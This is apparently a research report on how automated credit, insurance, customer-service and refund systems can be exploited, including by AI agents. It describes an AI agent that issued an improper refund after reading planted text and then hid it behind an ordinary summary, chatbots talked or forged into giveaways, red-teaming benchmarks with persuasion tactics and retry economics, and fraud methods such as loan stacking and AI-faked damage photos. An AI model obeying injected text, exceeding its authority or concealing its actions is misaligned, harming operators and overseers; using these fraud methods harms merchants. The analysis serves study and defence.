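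Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, provide a way to estimate how much such experiments could change a model's answers. They divide the variation in those answers into shares due to what the user wants, how the request is worded, and a remainder that appears even when the prompt stays the same. An agent can exploit the variation due to wording by rewriting a request, and the remainder by repeating it. Among five open-weight models, larger ones usually responded more to what the user wanted, but the improvement was uneven and often modest.

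Insurance decisions give agents more to exploit because each one combines many smaller judgements. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* warns that a single model may miss a breach of the insurer's rules when it must infer the decisive fact from several others. An applicant could disclose everything truthfully and still get cover that the insurer meant to refuse.

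*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 motor, property and health insurance claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 percent. Human experts who reviewed a sample were right about 97 percent of the time on whether to pay and about 96 percent of the time on the amount.

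Small errors add up over many judgements. The most accurate model judged 95.5 percent of individual rules correctly, and a claim involved 23 rules on average. If its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right about 35 percent of the time, which is close to the benchmark's best result of 36.9 percent.

The models made errors both for and against claimants. A policyholder can't switch insurers after an accident, but an agent can appeal every wrongful refusal and has no reason to challenge an overpayment. An insurer could therefore lose money even if its errors were balanced at first.

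There is no direct evidence that autonomous agents exploit underwriters in these ways, and no agent in the studies above shopped around for a loan or a policy. The studies also don't show how closely competing lenders' errors are correlated, which determines the gain from comparing quotes. Measuring that would require quotes from many lenders for the same applicants, along with records of who later repaid.

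### Borrowing before the records update

Lenders can also make inconsistent decisions because they can't see each other's loans. Suppose a borrower can afford to repay 500 dollars, and five lenders will each lend up to 300 to someone with no other debts. If every loan appeared in the borrower's records immediately, the first lender would offer 300, the second 200 and the others nothing. A borrower who applies to all five before the records update can get 1,500. Each lender made a reasonable decision with the information it had, but together they lent three times what the borrower can repay.

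This practice, called loan stacking, is common among people who use "buy now, pay later" credit, which splits a purchase into a few interest-free payments. CFPB's *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025), a study by the US consumer finance regulator, matched records from six large lenders. In 2022, 33 percent of borrowers had loans from more than one of them at the same time. Most of the loans did not appear in credit records.

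Stacking doesn't necessarily lead to losses. The purchases averaged only $142, and borrowers defaulted on 2 percent of these loans, compared with 10 percent of their credit cards. The regulator thinks automatic repayments probably explain the difference. Many borrowers may have spread their purchases over several lenders for convenience, without knowing what the lenders could see.

In *Buy Now, Pay Later*, Guttman-Kenney and Zhang (2026) explain that US lenders keep buy-now-pay-later loans out of credit records because they fear that recording frequent short loans would lower their customers' credit scores, and that competitors would use the records to poach profitable customers. Lenders in the United Kingdom do share this information, but they can see others' records only if they contribute their own, and they can't use the records for marketing.

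Even shared records are often out of date, because most lenders report monthly. A study of Experian's credit data, summarised by GeoDS (2025), a British academic data service, estimated that real-time records could help lenders avoid about 21 percent of potentially inappropriate approvals and would also raise total approvals from 20.4 to 23.1 percent of applications.

An agent could send all five applications within a minute, so a daily update would come too late. The agent would be committing fraud if it left out other loans or pending applications when a lender asked about them. The 2022 figures describe human borrowers and don't show how many of them stacked loans deliberately.

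### AI on both sides of a medical claim

US health insurance is the clearest case in which both sides already use AI. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) describes how hospitals and doctors use AI to code and bill for treatment, while insurers use it to review and deny claims.

A hospital gets paid according to the diagnoses it records, and an additional diagnosis can move a patient into a better-paid category. An AI tool can search the patient's file for such diagnoses. For example, if a blood test after bowel surgery shows anaemia, the hospital can record it and may receive more money, even if the treatment stays the same. The diagnosis may be accurate, in which case the hospital has gained by finding a fact that counts in its favour under the payment rules, much as an applicant's agent might.

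The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of US health insurers, puts the cost of this at $942 million between 2023 and 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). About 70 percent of that came from additional diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association found no matching change in patients' care.

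The insurers have an interest in this conclusion, and the American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacks necessary context. The $942 million is the estimated cost of the whole increase in recorded complexity, so AI may be responsible for only part of it. Some hospitals may also have failed to record genuine conditions before they had the tools. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead.

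Hospitals are making these claims, not autonomous agents, but the dispute suggests that software can be used to profit from a payment rule on a large scale without anyone inventing facts.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018 the US property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a programme that used automated valuations to make cash offers for homes, which it then resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the programme, having written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter. Adverse selection is only one possible explanation for the write-down, although people often cite the case as an example of sellers taking advantage of an algorithm.

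A distant buyer may face adverse selection because homeowners know more about their houses than it does. Suppose the buyer's valuations have a standard deviation of $20,000 around the true value, and owners accept any offer above that value. If the buyer offers its full valuation for each house, half of the owners accept, and it overpays them by about $16,000 on average. If it lowers every offer by $20,000, only 16 percent accept, and it still overpays them by about $10,500 on average.

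Such a business can work if owners will accept less in return for a quick and certain sale. If they would give up 40,000 for this, the buyer can offer 20,000 below its valuation and 84 percent of them will accept. The buyer then gains about 14,000 on average, before its own costs.

Zillow itself blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. It had to predict what a home would sell for months later, after repairs. If it expected a $400,000 house to rise by 5 percent and the price stayed the same, it would fall $20,000 short of its plan, even if the owner knew nothing that Zillow didn't. According to press reports at the time, managers had also raised offers above the software's figures to buy more homes, which would be a business decision rather than a valuation error.

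Zillow's records could help separate the two explanations by comparing the homes it bought with those whose owners turned down its offers. A bad market forecast would make its valuations too high for both groups, while adverse selection would make them too high mainly for the homes it bought. Without that comparison, a large write-down across the whole stock of homes, after price growth had slowed, fits a forecasting error at least as well as adverse selection. Some adverse selection is likely whenever a buyer makes offers to better-informed owners, but Zillow's loss doesn't show how much there was.

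## Talking customer-service agents into unauthorised concessions

Unlike lenders and insurers, which usually decide from a form, a customer-service agent talks with the customer before it decides, so the customer can argue with it. A *concession* is a refund, discount or exception that the agent then grants against its operator's policy. The customer gains by changing one system's answer, rather than by choosing between the answers of several systems as an applicant who shops around does.

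### How a service agent reaches a decision

The operator writes its rules in ordinary language, for example that customers can return unopened goods within 30 days. The language model receives this policy at the start of every conversation, followed by the customer's messages. It also has software tools for looking up orders and changing the company's records. The model can issue a refund with one of these tools, and no employee needs to approve it. A promise alone can also cost the company money if the company chooses to honour it or a court enforces it.

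Much of the research uses τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer contacts a customer-service agent about an order or a flight. According to *CAST* (2026), the test's simulated shop has 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can change records. In the airline version, six of the agent's 13 tools can change records.

A customer can try to persuade the agent about the facts or about the rules. Many policies depend on facts that only the customer knows, such as whether a vase arrived broken, and the agent may accept a false claim or a fabricated photograph. The rules are vulnerable because the model receives them as text, just as it receives the customer's messages. Unlike conventional refund software, a language model can follow an instruction typed into the comments box, and nothing in its basic design guarantees that it will follow only the operator's instructions.

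*Prompt injection* is text that leads a language model to follow the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the customer types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, someone plants it in a document or web page that the agent will read later. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 was asked to summarise a telecom forum thread that contained planted text. The agent refunded a non-refundable gift-card order and then delivered an ordinary summary, so whoever requested the summary had no obvious reason to suspect anything wrong.

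Operators could tell their agents to refuse every exception, but companies grant some on purpose to keep good customers. An agent allowed to make exceptions has to distinguish deserving requests from merely persuasive ones, often with only the customer's account to go on.

### How often models agree at once

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measures how often a model agrees to an improper request in its first reply. Zhang wrote 10 scripts for each of 10 services, including an airline, a hotel, a bank, a car dealer and a healthcare portal. Each script is a single customer message asking for something the agent should not give. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 each answered all 100 scripts.

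Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then each scored the benchmark's 500 replies from 0 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), giving 1,000 scores. Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the customer.

The scripts succeeded about 56 percent of the time against airline support and 28 percent against the hotel's front desk. They succeeded 13 to 17 percent of the time against the bank, the car dealer and an electronics retailer's hotline, and 2 to 6 percent against housing, healthcare and a second-hand marketplace. Success rates for the five broad families of technique ranged from 10 to 26 percent, with the lowest rate for the family that included blunt demands to disregard the rules. The two judges ranked the families in nearly the same order.

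The differences between services are hard to interpret, because the scripts contained different kinds of requests. Most of the healthcare scripts were requests for medical records rather than money, so the low rate there may show only that models tend to refuse requests for private data. The airline agent's instructions were to follow all airline policies, but they did not include the fare and refund rules. A real airline would presumably supply them, and a model with a specific rule to apply might refuse more often. Each service had only 10 scripts, so one script that always works adds 10 percentage points to the rate.

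Zhang's success rate also counts promises rather than losses, because the agents had no tools and could not pay anyone. A score of 4 includes replies in which the agent agreed to a request it had no power to carry out. Zhang recorded only the first reply, so the benchmark does not show which agents would have backed out later or given in after more argument.

After adjustment for the service and the judge, the success rate was 6.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.1, 8.5 percent against GPT-4o, 14.0 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.5 percent against GPT-5 and 26.5 percent against DeepSeek V3.2. The gap between the two most resistant models and the two least resistant is probably real, but the order within each pair is uncertain. For example, the 95 percent confidence intervals for GPT-5 (16.1 to 26.3 percent) and DeepSeek (20.9 to 31.7 percent) overlap.

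Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Zhang treated all the scores as independent when each reply received two, one from each judge. If the judges always agreed, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored their own replies.

### What retries add

A refusal doesn't stop a customer from asking again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Applied to Zhang's rates, the formula gives:

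| Model | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 18% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 36% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 53% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.5% | 60% | 95% |

The most resistant model is four times as hard to persuade as the least resistant in a single attempt, but only about twice as hard over ten attempts.

Retrying suits software better than people because each attempt costs software less. Suppose a concession is worth 50 and each conversation succeeds 6.5 percent of the time. Winning the concession then takes about 15 conversations on average. A person who spends ten minutes on each and values an hour at 20 would use about 51 worth of time, slightly more than the concession is worth. An automated claimant that pays 0.05 per conversation would spend about 0.77.

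If the company improves its system until only 1 percent of tries succeed, a person would have to spend an average of 333 to succeed and would give up. The automated claimant would spend an average of 5 and still make a profit of 45. Defences that deter people may therefore do little against software unless the company also limits the number of tries.

Real tries are not independent, however. Zhang's 6.5 percent is an average over 100 scripts, and each model answered each script only once. The model may have had a 6.5 percent chance of agreeing to each script, or it may always agree to a few scripts and never to the rest. In the second case, sending the same message ten times still succeeds only 6.5 percent of the time. If the model has a 13 percent chance of agreeing to each script in one half of the set and no chance in the other half, ten tries succeed about 38 percent of the time. Any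 such variation between scripts makes the average chance of success over several tries lower than the formula predicts.

A company's records also link tries, because a customer-service agent that can see the customer has already asked twice may become more suspicious. But an automated claimant can learn from each refusal and change its story, so its later tries may be more likely to succeed than its first. The ten-try column is a rough guide to what persistence could achieve, not a forecast for any particular company.

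### How consistently agents repeat a decision

Evidence on how much retries achieve comes from tests that give an agent the same task many times. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure for this called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent handles a task correctly in all of k tries. It differs from the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. If an agent attempts a task n times and gets it right c times, the estimates for that task are:

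pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in six of eight tries has a pass@2 of 1 − 1/28, or 96 percent, but a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54 percent. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. Unlike the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues used, pass^k gives no credit for failing every time.

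Pass^k suits the problem of the persistent customer, who needs the agent to make only one mistake. When the task is to refuse an improper request, the chance of at least one mistake in k tries is 1 − pass^k, or 46 percent for two tries in the example. The customer's chance of getting the concession is at most that, because the agent can make a mistake without granting the request.

Current models still make such mistakes. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models, runs the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 20 November 2026, the best model on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page scored 80.0 percent. A newer test about banking is much harder. Figures from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, imply that the best model gets about 37 percent of its tasks right on the first try.

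These scores don't show how often an agent pays out wrongly, because agents also lose marks for refusing legitimate requests. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse, while others require it to carry out a legitimate request.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether repeated tries at a task are independent. It ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46 percent of its tries. It failed all 20 tries on 77 tasks, succeeded in all 20 on 44, and had mixed results on the other 386, about three quarters of the total. If every try had been an independent draw with a 46 percent chance of success, the model would almost certainly not have had 20 identical results on even one task.

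Newer models were generally more consistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9 percent, although it ranked fifth by success on a single try. Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6 percent.

These tasks tested competence rather than resistance to persuasion. If refusals follow a similar pattern, an agent would always refuse many of a persistent claimant's requests, and the outcome of many others would depend on chance. Retrying helps only with the second kind. A claimant can't tell in advance which kind a request is, but it can drop one after a few refusals and try others.

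### Persuasion over a whole conversation

Several research groups have built automated customers that keep arguing. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM describe one that plans its arguments around the policy that the customer-service agent must follow. It outperformed general methods such as emotional manipulation. The simple defences they tried gave some protection, but not enough. An attacker could realistically know a shop's refund policy, since most shops publish their terms, but is less likely to know its internal rules about goodwill payments.

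*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers that could not see the shop's policy. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and tried to obtain something the policy explicitly prohibited. Six models took turns as the shop's agent, with 33 tools that changed a simulated database. In one of the 17 situations, the customer wants a refund on a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which requires an approval the customer lacks.

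In the simplest version, the simulated customer knew its goal and the relevant facts but had no prepared strategy. In another, it had a background story and a list of tactics to work through as the agent resisted. The researchers also tried placing an honest, unrelated request earlier in the same conversation. The table shows how often each agent failed:

| Shop's agent | No prepared strategy | Prepared strategy | Prepared strategy after an honest request |
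|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

The first column is probably the best guide to how well an ordinary shopping agent would do if its owner simply told it to get a refund. Preparation roughly doubled the average failure rate, and adding an unrelated honest request raised it by another 17 percentage points.

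Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute that second increase to trust built by the honest request. Conversation length alone does not explain the increase, because for two of the agents, failures were more common after an honest request (57 percent) than in conversations of similar length without one (40 percent). Reminding two agents of the full policy just before the improper request made almost no difference, so forgetting the rules is unlikely to be the main cause.

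The failure rates in the table overstate how often customers won unauthorised concessions, because they also count agents that wrongly refused a legitimate request. After an agent had resisted every tactic, the simulated customer asked for something the policy allowed, and the agent failed if it refused. When the customer had a prepared strategy, checks placed outside the model lowered the failure rate by only 8 to 9 percentage points on average.

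In some runs, the attacking model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused to play a manipulative customer, and the researchers discarded those conversations. A commercial AI agent might likewise refuse if a customer told it to lie for a refund. Such refusals give companies some protection, but a customer can choose a model that refuses less often, and many unauthorised concessions don't require the agent to lie.

### Promises that companies did not honour

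The best-known incidents cost companies little or nothing. In December 2023, a user got a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to say it would sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. The Autopian reported that the dealer did not sell the car at that price and dropped the chatbot. Another user posed as a manager and talked the same chatbot into lowering the price of a used Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300. According to The Decoder, the chatbot also added a test drive with a restaurant visit and a luxury weekend at a resort.

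The $1 price was a stunt, since no buyer could reasonably have believed it was a real offer. The 7 percent discount on the Trax is more worrying for a company because discounts of that size are ordinary, and an employee might approve it without noticing how the customer obtained it.

Reporters for Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* tried the same stunt on other dealers' chatbots and failed. Publicity usually makes such stunts hard to repeat, because suppliers fix a flaw once screenshots of it spread. A claimant who wants money rather than attention would keep the flaw quiet and ask for a smaller concession.

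A British case from February 2026 came closer to a real loss. A customer spent about an hour persuading a small online shop's chatbot to create a discount and then increase it. According to dev.ua, the discount rose from 25 percent to 80 percent on an order worth at least £8,000. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, and the shop's checkout rejected its made-up code. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that the customer then paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order's comments.

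The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. The checkout had protected the shop because it took discount codes from a separate list that the chatbot couldn't change. All accounts of the case go back to one anonymous Reddit post by someone who described himself as the owner, so the evidence is weak.

### Concessions that companies paid for

The customer was honest in the clearest recent case of a company honouring a chatbot's mistake. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered C$27,162.79 for a used car that the dealer valued at about C$20,000. The dealer told reporters that the chatbot had mistaken the customer's loan balance for the car's price. When the customer asked for C$28,000, the chatbot replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian. The dealer withdrew the offer, then reinstated the original figure after the broadcaster CBC asked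 about it, according to Carscoops.

The mistake cost the dealer more than C$7,000. The customer had used no trick, and publicity seems to have decided the outcome. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline likewise had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. Both incidents show that a chatbot's error can cost a company money, but neither customer persuaded the chatbot to make the error.

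Persuasion caused real losses at a shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, which an AI agent called Claudius ran for three weeks in late 2025. The AI developer Anthropic had set up the experiment and invited the staff to test it. Joanna Stern of the *Journal* describes it in an article republished by To Vima. One reporter needed hours and more than 140 messages to get Claudius to make everything free for a day. A colleague then cited a made-up company rule, and all the prices dropped to zero again. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

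Anthropic then installed a newer model and gave Claudius an AI manager, which at first stopped the giveaways. The first reporter returned with forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers and all profit-making. Claudius passed them to the manager, which also accepted them, and everything became free again.

This is strong evidence that people can talk an AI agent into giving away real goods. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, since the journalists had been invited to cause trouble and risked nothing by lying. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the version its customers use. On the other hand, few shops could afford to pay someone to read every conversation, and the losses came to light partly because the journalists wanted to write about them.

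A longer trial in Anthropic's offices shows how concessions can move from one category to another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that adding the AI manager cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent and halved the number of free items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. A company that tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it denied.

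Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Claudius and its manager also ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. Having Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price worked better, and made its offers more realistic. Some staff still looked for profitable errors and tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price.

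Companies have started to pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their service chatbots. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that one security researcher earned more than $50,000 from a few weekends of such testing. The payments confirm that deployed chatbots have serious flaws, but they are for security problems in general, so they do not measure how many customers obtain improper refunds.

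### When the customer is also an AI agent

People already use AI to prepare for disputes with companies. In WSOC-TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026), a Charlotte-area fitness teacher credits AI with helping her recover money, though she picked the claim herself.

There is no documented case so far of a customer's autonomous agent talking a company's deployed agent into a concession that the company's policy prohibited. TACT-Bench comes closest, with AI on both sides, but the shop and its money were fictional. In the newsroom, one AI agent persuaded another in a live business, but Claudius only passed on a forgery that a journalist had written.

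The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that this does not happen. A company often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the text in a chat window. A successful claimant has no reason to publicise the method, and the company would have no reason to investigate a small refund that looks legitimate in its records.

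## Refund systems that accept fabricated evidence

Talking a service agent into a refund often takes more than one conversation, but many refund systems decide from just a form and a photograph. A fake photograph of broken goods can get money out of such a system even if the system always applies its policy of paying for broken goods correctly.

### From complaint to payment

Suppose a customer claims that a $20 vase arrived in pieces. An automated claim typically goes through four steps:

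1. The customer selects the order and a reason for the complaint.
2. The customer uploads a photograph of the damage.
3. Software gives the claim a risk score. In the National Retail Federation's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), an interview by the US retailers' trade body, David Sobie of the returns company Happy Returns lists timing, geography, frequency and past behaviour among the signals.
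4. If the amount is below a threshold and the score is low, the software pays at once. Otherwise, a person reviews the claim.

Sobie wants most shoppers to keep getting immediate refunds while a small set of flagged returns goes to review. His company also scans the barcodes of items that customers hand in. Damaged goods often skip that check because few sellers want a smashed vase or a rotten melon back. For such cases, Chinese shopping platforms have a "refund only" rule that lets customers get their money back without returning anything. A photograph may then be the only evidence of the damage.

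Photographs used to be better evidence because they were harder to fake. If a convincing fake takes an hour of editing and the claimant values an hour at $20, the fake costs as much as the refund on the vase. If an image generator cuts the time to a minute, it costs 33 cents. Checking time has not fallen as much, since a reviewer may still have to compare the picture with the order, look up the delivery and write to the customer. A Beijing lawyer told Xiao (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, that a buyer can easily send an AI-made picture, but a merchant will struggle to prove that AI made it.

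### When checking a claim pays

Suppose each review costs the company $8 and always reaches the right answer. Reviewing the vase claim saves $20 if the claim is fraudulent and nothing if it is honest. Reviewing all such claims therefore pays only if more than 8/20, or 40 percent, of them are fraudulent.

Real reviewers miss some fakes. If a review costs c and catches a share d of fraudulent claims, the break-even fraud rate for a refund of V is c/(d × V). If reviewers catch 80 percent of the fakes, the break-even rate for the vase rises to 50 percent. For a $200 claim, it is 5 percent.

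Scott (2025) warns in *AI reviews are the latest threat to online sellers* that sellers may lose the supposedly damaged stock as well as the refund. The lost stock adds to the total loss but doesn't affect whether a claim is worth reviewing, because refusing the claim won't bring the stock back. If the vase cost the seller $12, a successful fraud leaves the seller $12 worse off than making no sale and $20 worse off than refusing the refund.

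Large US retailers estimate that 9 percent of their returns are fraudulent, according to the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). At that rate, even reviewers who made no mistakes would save more than they cost only on claims above about $89.

A risk score helps by concentrating the fraud. Suppose a company receives 1,000 claims of $20 each, of which 90 are fraudulent, and its software flags 100 claims that include half of the fraudulent ones. The fraud rate among the flagged claims is 45 percent, just above break-even:

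| Policy | Cost of reviews | Fraudulent refunds paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | $0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Review every claim | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Review only the flagged claims | $800 | $900 | $1,700 |

The company knows that it will still pay 45 fraudulent claims under the cheapest policy. Reviewing the other 900 claims, which include those 45, would not save money until the number of fraudulent ones reached 570, with the number of honest ones unchanged. By then the company would be losing $11,400 on the fraudulent claims. Cheap fabrication could therefore multiply the fraud almost thirteenfold before the company had a reason, on this calculation, to review the pictures.

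The calculation treats the fraud rate as fixed, although reviews also deter people. How much they deter depends on the penalty for getting caught. If the company only refuses the claim, a claimant still makes about $2 per attempt when nine claims in ten are reviewed. If getting caught costs the claimant $80, reviewing one claim in five at random is enough to remove the profit. The lawyer in Xiao's article points out that platforms often can't impose such a penalty, because a banned user may come back with another account.

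More reviews also mean more delays for honest customers. In the survey by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, 71 percent of shoppers said a poor returns experience would make them less likely to buy from a retailer again.

### The Hengshan fruit case

A court in Hengshan county, Hunan province, China, convicted a man surnamed Tan of fraud for repeatedly claiming refunds with fabricated pictures. The fullest account is *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (July 2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News. Tan ordered expensive fruit online and used AI software to make pictures in which it looked rotten or mouldy. He obtained refunds without returning the fruit, then sold it cheaply.

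Over four months, Tan placed more than 100 orders. The court found he had obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth more than 16,000 yuan (about $2,300). Police seized 75 phones he had used. He repaid everything before the verdict, which would normally have meant six to nine months in prison, possibly suspended. Because he already had a fraud conviction from 2024, the court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan.

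The evidence in this case is unusually good because police recovered records of the forgeries and Tan confessed. The case also shows the limits of judging claims one at a time. Each durian or box of fruit was worth about 250 yuan ($35), so a threshold that looked sensible for a single claim would not have limited the total. The losses were spread across several merchants, and a platform that could see orders from many shops reported Tan to the police in January 2026.

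Before the arrest, platforms had marked the whole county as high-risk. A police officer told CCTV News that residents could not buy durians or cherries online because merchants would not ship them to a Hengshan address. Location probably helped to predict fraud there, but merchants could not tell from an address whether any other resident was honest.

### Different answers to the same claim

A payment threshold creates a similar inconsistency. If software automatically pays claims up to $50, it will pay a $49 claim supported by a picture that a reviewer would reject in a $51 claim. The cost of checking may justify the threshold, but the amount claimed has no bearing on whether the goods were broken.

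Account age is a better reason for treating claims differently, provided that fraud is more common among new accounts. A law professor quoted by Xiao wants people to review claims from new accounts, claims from customers who often request refunds, and claims on large orders, while software handles ordinary small ones. Even then, two customers with identical broken vases can get different answers because one has shopped there for years, so a dishonest long-time customer can be trusted more than an honest new one.

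The merchant and the platform can also disagree on a marketplace. A clothing merchant told Xiao about a buyer who wanted a refund because a garment didn't fit. They agreed that the buyer would cut it up and keep it. The buyer's photographs looked wrong to the merchant because the garment's bow and pattern were missing, and an AI tool also indicated that the images might be composites. When she listed the problems, the buyer dropped the request, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to step in. The merchant refused, but the platform refunded the buyer.

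The platform's decision may have made sense for the platform. If a review costs it $8 and the $20 refund comes out of the merchant's money, a review saves the platform nothing directly, whatever the fraud rate. The platform gains from reviews only if they lead fewer merchants to leave or complain. The merchant bears the loss but doesn't make the final decision.

Fighting a claim can also cost a merchant far more than $8. A porcelain seller in the same article received forged pictures of broken items, then threats after she spotted the forgeries. She had a courier film the packing, asked the police for advice, contacted the platform repeatedly, and listed no new products for several days. The clothing merchant said that refusing refunds can also bring bad reviews and complaints, which lower a shop's rating and visibility. Many merchants would therefore do better to refund a cheap item than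 to fight the claim.

Good records don't always settle a refund dispute either. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus shop owner in Jiaxing who films every package before it leaves but still received several suspicious refund-only claims over three months. A film of sound fruit leaving the shop can't show its condition on arrival, so it can't distinguish a false claim from one made by an honest buyer whose oranges rotted on the way.

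Fabricated evidence doesn't have to be convincing to get a refund if nobody with the power to refuse the claim looks at it closely. A merchant quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* called a customer's pictures obvious fakes, but the customer kept insisting on a refund.

Software that detects fakes could lower the cost of checking, but it can also flag genuine photographs. Suppose 90 of 1,000 photographs are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the genuine ones. It flags 81 fakes and about 46 genuine photographs, so more than a third of the photographs it flags are genuine. This accuracy is good enough for choosing which claims to review, but not for refusing them automatically. In the survey by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, 85 percent of retailers used AI or machine learning against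 return fraud, but only 45 percent considered it effective.

### How much return fraud involves AI

The most quoted figure comes from the same survey, which projected that US customers would return goods worth $849.9 billion in 2025. If fraudulent returns are worth as much as other returns on average, the 9 percent that are fraudulent would be worth about $76 billion.

The 9 percent figure is a rough average of estimates from respondents whose companies track fraud. The survey covered 358 e-commerce professionals at large retailers. Happy Returns also sells returns services, so it benefits if retailers worry about fraud. More importantly, the survey's fraud categories include decoy items, empty boxes and overstated quantities, but not fake pictures of damage. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* repeats the figure, although the survey did not measure how much of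 the fraud involved AI.

Companies that handle returns or sell fraud protection have published other figures:

- ReBound Returns identified £29 million in "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months, as reported by Singsit (2026), in *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*. A return that looks suspicious is not a proven fraud.
- Happy Returns attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders in early 2026 to organised networks. This comes from its internal data and covers fraud of all kinds.
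- Forter's chief marketing officer writes in TechRadar's *AI image tools* that the company stopped a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered pictures of damage.

Only Forter's amount is tied to AI, and Forter sells products to prevent this kind of abuse. Its article also cites a finding by the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, that 57 percent of merchants had seen refund and policy abuse increase over the past year. That figure, too, includes abuse that didn't involve AI.

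None of these figures measures the share of return fraud that involves AI. *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that in July 2026, loss-prevention specialists at more than 60 major retailers named telephone and gift-card scams and cargo theft among their top concerns. Fake photographs may not yet be a leading problem for large US chains, but small online shops may be worse affected because they depend more on pictures.

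News reports show that the practice has spread beyond China. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) describes a Los Angeles pizzeria whose owner caught a customer using an AI-made picture of a burnt pizza to seek a full refund. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar accusation about a delivery order. These stories can't show how common the fraud is, because they cover only the fakes that somebody noticed. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) describes a surge in false claims, but AI wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

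### People with image tools

In the Hengshan case, Tan chose and ordered the fruit, found buyers for it, and used an AI tool to alter the pictures. The sellers blame customers, and none of them describes an autonomous agent that fabricated evidence and claimed a refund.

An agent could in principle take over the work Tan did on a screen, but someone would still have to receive the durians and sell them. Physical goods need a delivery address, which limits how far automation can expand this kind of fraud and gives investigators something to trace. The limit is weaker when the customer wants to consume the product rather than resell it, as with a takeaway meal.

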